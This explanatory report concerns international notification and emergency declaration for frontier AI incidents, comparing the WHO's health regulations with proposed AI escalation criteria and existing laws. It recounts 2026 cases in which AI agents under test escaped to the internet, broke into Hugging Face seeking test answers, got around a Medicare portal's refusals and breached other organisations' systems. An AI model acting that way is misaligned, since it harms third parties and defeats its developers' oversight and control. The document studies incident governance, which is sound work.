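# International notification and emergency declaration for frontier AI incidents

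## What notification and emergency declaration are, and why AI incidents raise the question

International notification is a state's duty to report a dangerous event to other states, or to an organisation acting for them, within a set time. An emergency declaration is a formal, temporary finding that such an event has become an international emergency. The best-known system of this kind covers infectious disease. A government that finds a dangerous outbreak must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO's Director-General can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

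Nothing comparable covers artificial intelligence. The question has come up because a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and people in many countries use the same ones, so a fault or theft in one place can do damage in another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that states set up cross-border arrangements in fields where systems connect: pathogens move with travellers, cyberattacks spread through shared infrastructure, and financial panics spread through linked markets. In each field, governments feared that a containable event would spread if they responded slowly or each acted alone.

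### The International Health Regulations

The rules on disease took a century and a half to reach their present form. Twelve states met in Paris in 1851 to discuss quarantine, because each country had its own rules and the differences hindered trade. Only three signed the resulting convention. More conferences followed, and in 1951 the WHO issued regulations on six diseases. It revised them in 1969 and renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR), which is still their name. By 1981, after the eradication of smallpox, states had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

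WHO members agreed in 1995 that the regulations' list of diseases was too narrow. The regulations also depended on official reports from the affected government and had no formal mechanism for coordinating an international response. Then SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease that was not on the list, appeared in southern China in late 2002. The member states finished the revision in 2005, and the new text entered into force on 15 June 2007. It covers any event that may spread disease across borders, whatever the cause, and gives governments a set of questions for deciding what to report. By June 2020 it bound 196 states, including all 194 WHO members.

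COVID-19 led to another set of changes, which the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, adopted in 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except for states that had formally rejected them. They add a level of alert above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency", and require each government to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. They also contain provisions on financing and on access to medical products.

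Under the regulations an outbreak passes through seven steps, and a regime for AI would need some version of each:

1. **Detection.** A doctor, a laboratory or a surveillance office notices something unusual. States must maintain the capacity to do this, and many have not: by 2015, 127 of the 196 could not meet the core requirements.
2. **Notification.** The state assesses the event. If it may amount to an international emergency, the national focal point, a single office that sends and receives such messages at all hours, informs the WHO.
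3. **Verification.** The WHO checks whether the event happened and how serious it is. It can also begin from a rumour or a newspaper story and ask the government to confirm it.
4. **Declaration.** The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, a group of experts chosen for that one event, which includes an expert whom the affected state nominates. The committee advises. The Director-General decides.
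5. **Temporary measures.** With the declaration come temporary recommendations, which might concern vaccination, the screening of travellers or the reasons for leaving a border open. They are advice, and governments can disregard them.
6. **Review.** The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the committee has to look at the evidence again.
7. **Ending.** The Director-General declares the emergency over.

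Directors-General have made nine such declarations since 2007, from swine flu in 2009 to the Ebola outbreak in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2026. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years. Nine is few for nearly two decades, so the great majority of the events that states report never lead to a declaration. Notification is the routine part of the system, and it has to work consistently for a declaration to come in time.

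After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, seven major reviews blamed part of the slow response on states that did not comply with the International Health Regulations. Some states lacked the means to detect an outbreak. Others had a reason not to report one, because neighbouring countries and airlines often respond to such reports with trade and travel restrictions that do more harm than the health risk justifies.

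### Incident, hazard, near miss, emergency, crisis

Officials deciding whether to report an event need terms for different levels of severity, and for AI these terms are still unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, so it used a working definition that covers both events that caused harm and events that could have.

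The nearest thing to a common vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Its definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out, and the main line they draw runs between actual and potential harm. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

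- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these. Near misses count as hazards. Both terms have a "serious" version, which covers deaths and irreversible disruption, among other things. The most severe category is the *AI disaster*, a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

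The OECD's definition of an incident is very broad, and includes psychological harm and damage to a company's reputation. A developer that infringes copyright while training a model may have caused an incident before anyone has used the product. Most incidents under this definition therefore do not concern foreign governments, so an international regime also needs a scale that measures urgency and spread. Nguyen proposed one in 2025 for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, an *incident* is limited in scope, contained and recoverable. An *emergency* moves faster and calls for immediate national or even international intervention. A *crisis*, the most severe stage, is a disruption that causes large-scale harm and often spreads across borders or sectors.

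A hypothetical case shows the difference between a hazard, a near miss, an incident, an emergency and a crisis. A software agent that runs on a frontier model helps to control a city's water pumps. The developer learns that a certain garbled sensor reading can lead the agent to shut the pumps down, which is a hazard. If the reading occurs and the agent sends the command, but an engineer cancels it in time, that is a near miss. If no engineer is watching and one district loses water overnight, it is an incident. If waterworks in five countries use the same agent, and pumps begin to stop in all of them within an hour while nobody is sure why, it is an emergency. If the water stays off for a week and hospitals and fire services begin to fail without it, the emergency has become a crisis.

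Breaches of control that cause no harm fit the OECD's scheme badly. Suppose a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to a server outside the company, and nothing further happens. Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, like the garbled sensor reading, because nobody was harmed. The developer's own staff would surely call it an incident, perhaps the worst in the company's history. For frontier models, it makes more sense to define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes, or directly contributes to, harm or a breach of its developer's control. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

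Gomez and colleagues observe that definitions set the scope of every later rule, from the reporting deadline to the threshold for an emergency. If a definition is too narrow, events in which AI played a real but indirect part go unreported, and if it is too broad, the people who receive the reports get more than they can handle.

Gomez and colleagues name three situations in which a grave incident stops being a matter for one country alone. Harm may already have occurred in several jurisdictions. It may still be local but spreading to other countries, so that someone abroad has to act to stop it, for instance where the faulty model or its server is located. Or the damage may stay in one country but be permanent, while others depend on what was lost; their example is a corrupted financial dataset on which foreign markets rely. For lesser cases they suggest an "alert", which would bring help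 to a government that lacks the expertise to investigate, or warn other developers that a safeguard has failed and theirs may fail the same way.

### Who sees the first signs

A health ministry is well placed to find an outbreak in its own hospitals, although the government may hide what it learns. The patients are in the country, any competent doctor can see the symptoms, and the law can require doctors to report them.

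The first signs of an incident involving a frontier model usually lie in a private company's records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers look for them. Automated filters screen user inputs and model outputs in real time and pass anything suspicious to slower programs for more thorough analysis. Other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Staff then separate the real incidents from the false alarms. All of this happens inside the company, and an outside government has no equivalent of a hospital ward to inspect.

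The company may also be abroad. A ministry in Lisbon can order a Lisbon hospital to hand over its records, but it has far less power over a developer in San Francisco. Gomez and colleagues call this an enforcement capacity gap, meaning that the harmed country may lack the legal authority or the technical means to make a foreign developer fix the problem. In health, the state that must notify is normally the one where the outbreak is. An AI incident may hurt people in one state while the evidence is in another, which may have noticed nothing.

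A developer does not see everything. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signals are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications that build on a model, and that no single actor can see them all. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers faults in running services, so it is only a rough guide to rarer, more serious events, but it suggests that automated monitoring misses a good deal. A developer that discovers that its model's weights have been stolen cannot watch what the thief does with them. Some campaigns leave no trace in a developer's systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Pravda/Doppelgänger, an influence operation with links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Only national intelligence work, journalists and media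 audits uncovered it.

Near misses are the hardest incidents to see from outside because there is no victim to complain. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

### What exists in October 2026

As of early October 2026, no binding international rule requires a state or company to report an AI incident across borders, and no international body has the power to declare an AI emergency. The existing mechanisms are national laws, voluntary arrangements and one channel between two governments.

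The European Union and California already require developers to report certain serious incidents to a public authority, and New York has passed a similar law. China has done more on emergency preparation than on international reporting. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

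Voluntary arrangements include the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and its common reporting framework, which the OECD hopes will serve as a global benchmark. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the monitor draws on reputable news media, so it includes an event only after journalists have reported it. The monitor is useful for research but of little help in the first 24 hours of an incident. In September 2026, the United States announced a government-to-government channel with China for AI incidents, which includes no other country.

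In September 2024, an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what is missing: a designated body to coordinate the response, standard protocols for reporting across jurisdictions, and technical teams ready to diagnose and contain the harm. Gomez and colleagues add that in April 2026 there were no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needed more than a national response, so even a government willing to warn others would have had to improvise them.

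Some of the missing parts may not need a treaty. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that the UN Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI. An organisation can adopt such protocols within its own mandate, without waiting for states to agree. A duty on states to notify would need their agreement, which can take years. In health, it took SARS to get governments to finish revising the international health rules in 2005, ten years after they had agreed that a revision was needed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers the same route for AI, in which global coordination follows a crisis.

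## Cross-border AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: who was told, and when

With no binding international rule, the companies behind the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 largely decided for themselves whom to tell, and when. In most of the known cases, a developer was testing an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) and had left off some of the safeguards in the public version. The agent then got into computers that belonged to somebody else. Nobody had meant it to attack a real target, and in most cases nobody noticed for weeks or months.

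### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there. OpenAI's technical report on the episode, published in August, is the main source for what happened inside OpenAI.

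Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was, but had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. (The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity in their research network. During the cleanup on 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the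 credentials because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was probably the attacker.

OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, five days after the victim's own disclosure. Fortune (2026) noted that, as of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Reuters reported around the same time that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for a week, which OpenAI's own dates support. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited the Reuters report in a letter to the company.

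OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. By 26 May, agents in its research environment had gained unauthorised access to the internet, and an internal team noticed at around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the agents' behaviour. The staff on call traced it to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down and the next day told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

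Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the signs as ones OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The software maker heard within a day. Telling vendors about flaws in their products is an established practice in the software industry, so OpenAI's staff knew what to do, but they had no such practice for an agent that kept getting out.

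The only dated notice to a government is the one Hugging Face gave to law enforcement on or before 16 July. OpenAI's chapter on its initial response mentions lawyers, security consultants, outside evaluators and the affected companies, but no government. OpenAI may not have had to notify one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the American state laws on AI incidents arguably did not cover the attack, and it treats OpenAI's public summary as voluntary.

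### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The search covered 141,006 test runs.

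Claude's instructions in these tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

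Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July, in a post that does not mention telling any government.

The search had also missed a case. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts to save time, and that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September. According to SecurityWeek, further analysis found no other case as serious.

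It is still unclear whether anyone had seen anything earlier. In August, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had observed unusual activity, including unexpected network traffic, before 23 July. He wrote in a follow-up letter that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the clearest example of a cross-border incident that affected a government. During an internal test on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files.

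The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The Australian government was angry mostly about how long it had taken to hear of the incident.

OpenAI found the breach during a review of its models' behaviour that it began after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" in the month between. The delay from break-in to notification is usually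 given as 84 days, but it was 83 by Australian dates because the break-in happened in the early morning of 19 June there.

What happened next is known in unusual detail. A parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October, and on 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them:

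- **10 September, 2.42 am.** OpenAI's email arrives in a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public about security flaws. Nobody reads it that day.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm.** The agency's security team finds the email in its daily sweep of the mailbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September.** After a weekend, the team begins to check whether the flaw is real. The head of information security gives other technology executives at the agency a first warning.
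- **15 September.** The team confirms the flaw. Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on the same day, according to TechRadar.
- **About 19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **24 September.** The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach.

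The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would publish before they were ready. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also said the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had not caught the intrusion. Canberra set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027.

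### The delays compared

Few dates are public for the breaches that occurred during tests of Gemini, Google's family of models. They took place in May 2026 and were confirmed only in September. In an earlier case, an espionage group misused a Claude model that was already on the market to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judges it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. By its own account, it spent the next ten days or so blocking accounts, informing victims and working with the authorities, and it told the public in November.

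In the table, delays are counted from the first day of the event. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range. An empty cell means no date is public.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public told | Event to discovery | Discovery to victim | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | | Mid-Sept 2025 | Within about 10 days | Within about 10 days | Nov 2025 | | Up to about 10 days | |
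| Anthropic, fourth breach | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | | | 9 Sept 2026 | 182–242 days | | 221–251 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of three breaches | Apr 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (two of three reached) | | 30 July 2026 | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Gemini tests | May 2026 | | | | Sept 2026 | | | 93–152 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 Aug 2026 | 10 Sept 2026 | 10 Sept 2026 | 24 Sept 2026 | 54 days | 30 days | 98 days |
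| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 (had already found it) | By 16 July 2026, by the victim | 16 July 2026 by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | 0 days | 5 days (victim), 10 days (OpenAI) |

### Late discovery and late disclosure

A long delay before notification can mean that the developer had not noticed the incident or that it had noticed and kept quiet, and these failures need different remedies. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its three breaches and then three days to tell the victims. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia.

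If a rule like the one in health had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard on 12 August instead of 10 September, which is 29 days sooner but still 55 days after the break-in. The victims in Anthropic's case would have heard on the Saturday instead of the Monday. Nothing would have changed for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told it on the day OpenAI made the connection. So a reporting deadline, the part of the health rules that people usually want to copy, would have removed about a third of the delay in the worst case of late disclosure and almost none elsewhere. The rest of the delay came before the developer knew, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

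That calculation accepts the companies' dates of discovery, but it isn't always clear when a company "knew" about an incident. In the table, OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it identified the victim. But the agents had already escaped its control by 26 May, when some of its staff saw them on the internet without permission. If the notification period had started then, a notice would have been due more than six weeks before the attack. If it had started with the alarm of 27 June, the notice would still have been due two weeks before. A rule that starts the period only once the developer has traced the harm to a victim would have missed all the time in which a warning could have prevented harm.

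The Medicare emails show a third way to lose time, after the notice has been sent. OpenAI chose a poor address, but Services Australia had published it for security reports. The message sat there for a day and a half and didn't reach the officials responsible for national cyber security until about 19 September. A national focal point like those in health would have given OpenAI an obvious address. The breach was minor and long over, but a nine-day delay would matter a great deal if the agent were still inside.

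A regime also cannot count on victims to raise the alarm. Hugging Face did, but it is a technology company with its own AI tools for detecting intruders. Services Australia did not notice what had happened, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. There is no reason to think anyone would have known about those cases if the developer had not looked for them.

The date of public disclosure gets most of the press attention but is the least useful column for judging a notification system. The public learned of GTG-1002 about two months after Anthropic detected it, but if the victims and the authorities heard within days, as Anthropic says, the people who could act had the information they needed. In the Hugging Face incident, the public knew of an attack before OpenAI did, and nobody outside the company could have known that its agents were responsible.

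### Incidents that are not in the table

The table includes only incidents that have been discovered and made public. It makes delays look shorter than they are because it omits incidents still undiscovered, and this effect is strongest for the most recent months. If an agent broke into a company's systems in August 2026 and the incident took as long to surface as Anthropic's January break-in, it would become public in March or April 2027.

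The known cases are also concentrated where people searched for them. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise its own attack, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to re-examine its transcripts, and OpenAI's wider review found the Medicare breach. The run of cases in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect a burst of searching more than a sudden change in how the models behaved. A developer may have no known incidents because it has never searched its logs.

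Most of the dates come from the companies themselves. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that policymakers depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about such events. OpenAI let outside investigators examine its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, but Casar complained that it had not released the logs he asked for. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported criticism of Irregular for giving a thin account of its part in such failures, and compared that account with a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned activity in the institute's own tests. The institute's report shows that an organisation can give a dated account if it wants to. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, gave the time of each detection and committed to an independent review. It also told the people and platforms affected.

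The empty cells under "Government told" are the hardest to interpret. A company may have told an official in confidence on the first day, or it may have told nobody. Outsiders would not know which, and there is no international register where a third country could check.

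## What must be notified: triggers and thresholds

In the summer of 2026, developers decided for themselves which of their agents' break-ins were worth reporting. A notification regime removes much of that discretion by defining in advance which events must be reported.

### How health officials decide what to report

Health officials use a one-page flowchart, Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. An official who hears of an outbreak first checks it against two lists of diseases.

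The official must notify the WHO of even a single case of the four diseases on the short list: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The longer list includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg and West Nile fever, as well as diseases that matter in a particular region, such as dengue. For these, the official must work through four questions to decide whether to notify. The same questions apply to any other event that might concern foreign countries, including one whose cause is unknown. The 2024 amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), single out clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first came to notice.

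The four questions are:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. If it answers yes to fewer, the flowchart ends at "not notified at this stage", and the official has to reassess the event when more information arrives. When there is too little information to answer the questions, the amended regulations say that the state "should" keep the WHO advised, where the 2005 text said only that it "may".

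An official can answer yes to two questions even if nobody has died and the cause is unknown. A cluster of mild but unfamiliar infections among airline crews would qualify, because it is unusual and likely to spread. To answer the question about restrictions, the official must predict how other governments will react, which isn't a medical judgment.

The short list largely applies the two-answer rule in advance. The flowchart describes a case of smallpox or SARS as "unusual or unexpected" and possibly serious, so the drafters had already answered yes to the first two questions. An automatic trigger like this is useful for AI because it settles the answers before anyone is under pressure. A company that has just lost control of a model has strong reasons to persuade itself that the impact isn't serious.

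### How reliably they decide

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked national focal points which of ten invented events they would report (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, 2011). Of the 193 focal points they invited, 142 replied. Seven public health experts answered the same questions separately, and an answer became the standard if at least five experts agreed on it.

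Of the ten events, the experts judged five notifiable, including a pneumonia that had killed health workers and heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water. The typical focal point recognised four of these five (a sensitivity of 80%). The experts would not have reported four others, such as injuries from an accidental explosion, and the typical focal point correctly left out only two of them (a specificity of 50%). The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, but 78% of the focal points would have reported it.

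About 64% of the offices also disregarded the two-answer requirement at least once, mostly by deciding not to notify after finding two or more yes answers. This did little damage, because if they had followed the rule strictly, the typical office would have left out only one of the four unimportant events and would not have caught significantly more of the important ones.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the flowchart on 175 real past events rather than ten invented ones. One investigator applied the flowchart to each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The flowchart caught 44 of these, a sensitivity of 95.6%. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, a specificity of only 38%, so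 it raised nearly two false alarms for each event it correctly flagged.

Edelstein and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile while states send few reports, because a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary message. They add that it could become a problem if the volume rose. If the WHO needed fewer false alarms, the researchers would tighten the questions on seriousness and unusualness, where the investigator's answers matched the experts' only 50% and 58% of the time, compared with 81% for international spread. However, the focal points in the earlier survey had particular trouble agreeing about the risk of spread, so 142 offices may still disagree on a question that one trained person answers well.

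Both studies measured judgement on paper. A WHO audit from the same period found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information about real events. Haustein and colleagues thought the likely causes were weak surveillance, poor communication inside governments, and politics, none of which a better set of questions would have fixed.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

There is no official equivalent of Annex 2 for AI. Gomez and colleagues have proposed a candidate, based on a review of how other fields, from nuclear safety to banking, escalate incidents. An assessor applies its eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results: escalate the incident internationally, send an alert, or do nothing.

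1. *Causation.* An AI system must have been part of the causal chain. The assessor also records how confident this finding is, and a doubtful case stays in the process while others gather evidence.
2. *Scope.* Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The framework excludes none.
3. *Immediate triggers.* Three kinds of event go straight to escalation without proof of harm. A model has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or somebody has taken the weights of a model that would significantly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. Or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
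4. *Pattern.* If the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, the assessor adds their harms together and judges the cluster as a single incident.
5. *Harm.* The harm must fall into one of ten categories, which range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. The incident escalates if the harm in any category reaches the fourth level ("severe") or the fifth ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
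6. *Cross-border spread.* The assessor asks whether harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions, whether it is still spreading, and whether stopping it needs international coordination.
7. *Irreversibility.* An incident that has stopped spreading can still escalate if the permanent part of the damage affects other countries.
8. *Near miss.* If harm was only narrowly avoided, and the same failure might occur in other developers' systems, the result is an alert.

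The immediate triggers correspond to the short list of diseases, which Gomez and colleagues cite as their clearest precedent. They don't require proof of harm for these triggers because the person who sees a danger begin, such as the theft of model weights, usually can't see where it will lead.

The trigger for lost control is the hardest to apply. It depends on whether the developer has a *confirmed* ability to intervene, so uncertainty should count against the company. On 8 July 2026, for example, three days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet, two days after its staff had finished dealing with an earlier escape. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any moment, and its lawyers would have argued that this amounted to control. An assessor could reasonably reply that the company's last attempt to contain the agents had failed. A government that adopted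 this trigger would have to specify in the text how it applies to such cases, because companies would otherwise interpret it in their own favour.

Annex 2 has a middle category, which the eight criteria lack, for diseases such as cholera that must always be assessed but not always notified. An equivalent list for AI might include any case in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. A compulsory assessment of the 27 June alarm at OpenAI would at least have brought it to someone whose job was to consider people outside the company.

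The irreversibility criterion is the most mathematical. Gomez and colleagues define a number *D*, the share of the earlier state of affairs that nobody can recover. It runs from 0, for full recovery, to 1, for none. The assessor estimates it separately at four layers:

- whether anyone can halt the harmful process;
- whether the responsible company can regain control of the system;
- whether engineers can restore the model and its data;
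- whether society can return to its earlier condition, including its trust in institutions.

If the company cannot regain control, *D* is 1 at the two later layers by definition, because restoration depends on control. Nobody knows the true value early on, so the assessor uses the worst one that the first reports allow and revises it later. Officials can stand down if they prepared for the worst unnecessarily, but they can't undo the mistake of treating permanent damage as temporary.

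The same number, *D*, enters a formula for total damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost for each affected organisation, *N* is the number of organisations, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. If a faulty model corrupts the records of 200 firms at a cost of €50,000 each, 40% of that is beyond recovery, and rebuilding costs €1 million, the damage is €5 million. The formula is meant to explain the idea to regulators, and the first decision depends only on the worst-case *D*. That seems a weakness, because *D* measures the share of a loss that is beyond recovery and not the size of the loss, so one deleted photograph with no backup has a *D* of 1. The requirement that the damage affect other countries therefore has to exclude trivial losses.

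The Pravda influence operation shows why the layers need separate estimates. It publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, and a 2025 audit found that leading chatbots repeated its claims as fact. Companies can block its websites, but new ones appear. No one controls all the training pipelines that have taken in the articles. Removing the articles' influence would mean retraining models across the industry, which is possible in principle but hardly practical. Nobody knows how to restore public trust in what chatbots say.

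### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, then varied the details of each to see which changes would alter the result. For each incident, they asked whether it would have escalated, at which step, and what evidence would have been available at different times.

The team chose cases to cover different kinds of risk and test the edges of the criteria, so the results can't show how often real incidents would escalate. The team also applied its own criteria. Nobody has yet tested this framework as Haustein's team tested Annex 2, by giving the same cases to many officials who had no part in writing the rules. The framework has eight criteria, most of which require several judgements, so it leaves more room for disagreement than the health version.

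The severity scale will underrate an incident that does moderate damage in several categories, because harm has to reach the fourth level in a single one. It also lacks adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. Regulators and developers agree that children need more protection, but the team found no practical way to raise the score when the victims are children.

### What the existing laws count as an incident

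The European Union and California have written their definitions into law, and they differ a good deal. Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
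- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report such incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers adds serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the theft of model weights and cyberattacks. A signatory must report a breach if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model played a causal role. This wording would probably cover at least some of the 2026 break-ins, although a company might dispute whether they were serious.

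California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill sets out, a "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
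- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model working with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Gomez and colleagues worry about the last exclusion because it may be very hard to prove how much a model contributed in a long chain of connected programs.

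The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It would have counted the theft or escape of a model's weights as a "safety incident" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

California's definition has a similar history. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an amendment added the condition that a theft or loss of control must result in death or injury. So legislators in both states considered rules that would have applied even if no one was hurt.

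### Whether the laws wait too long

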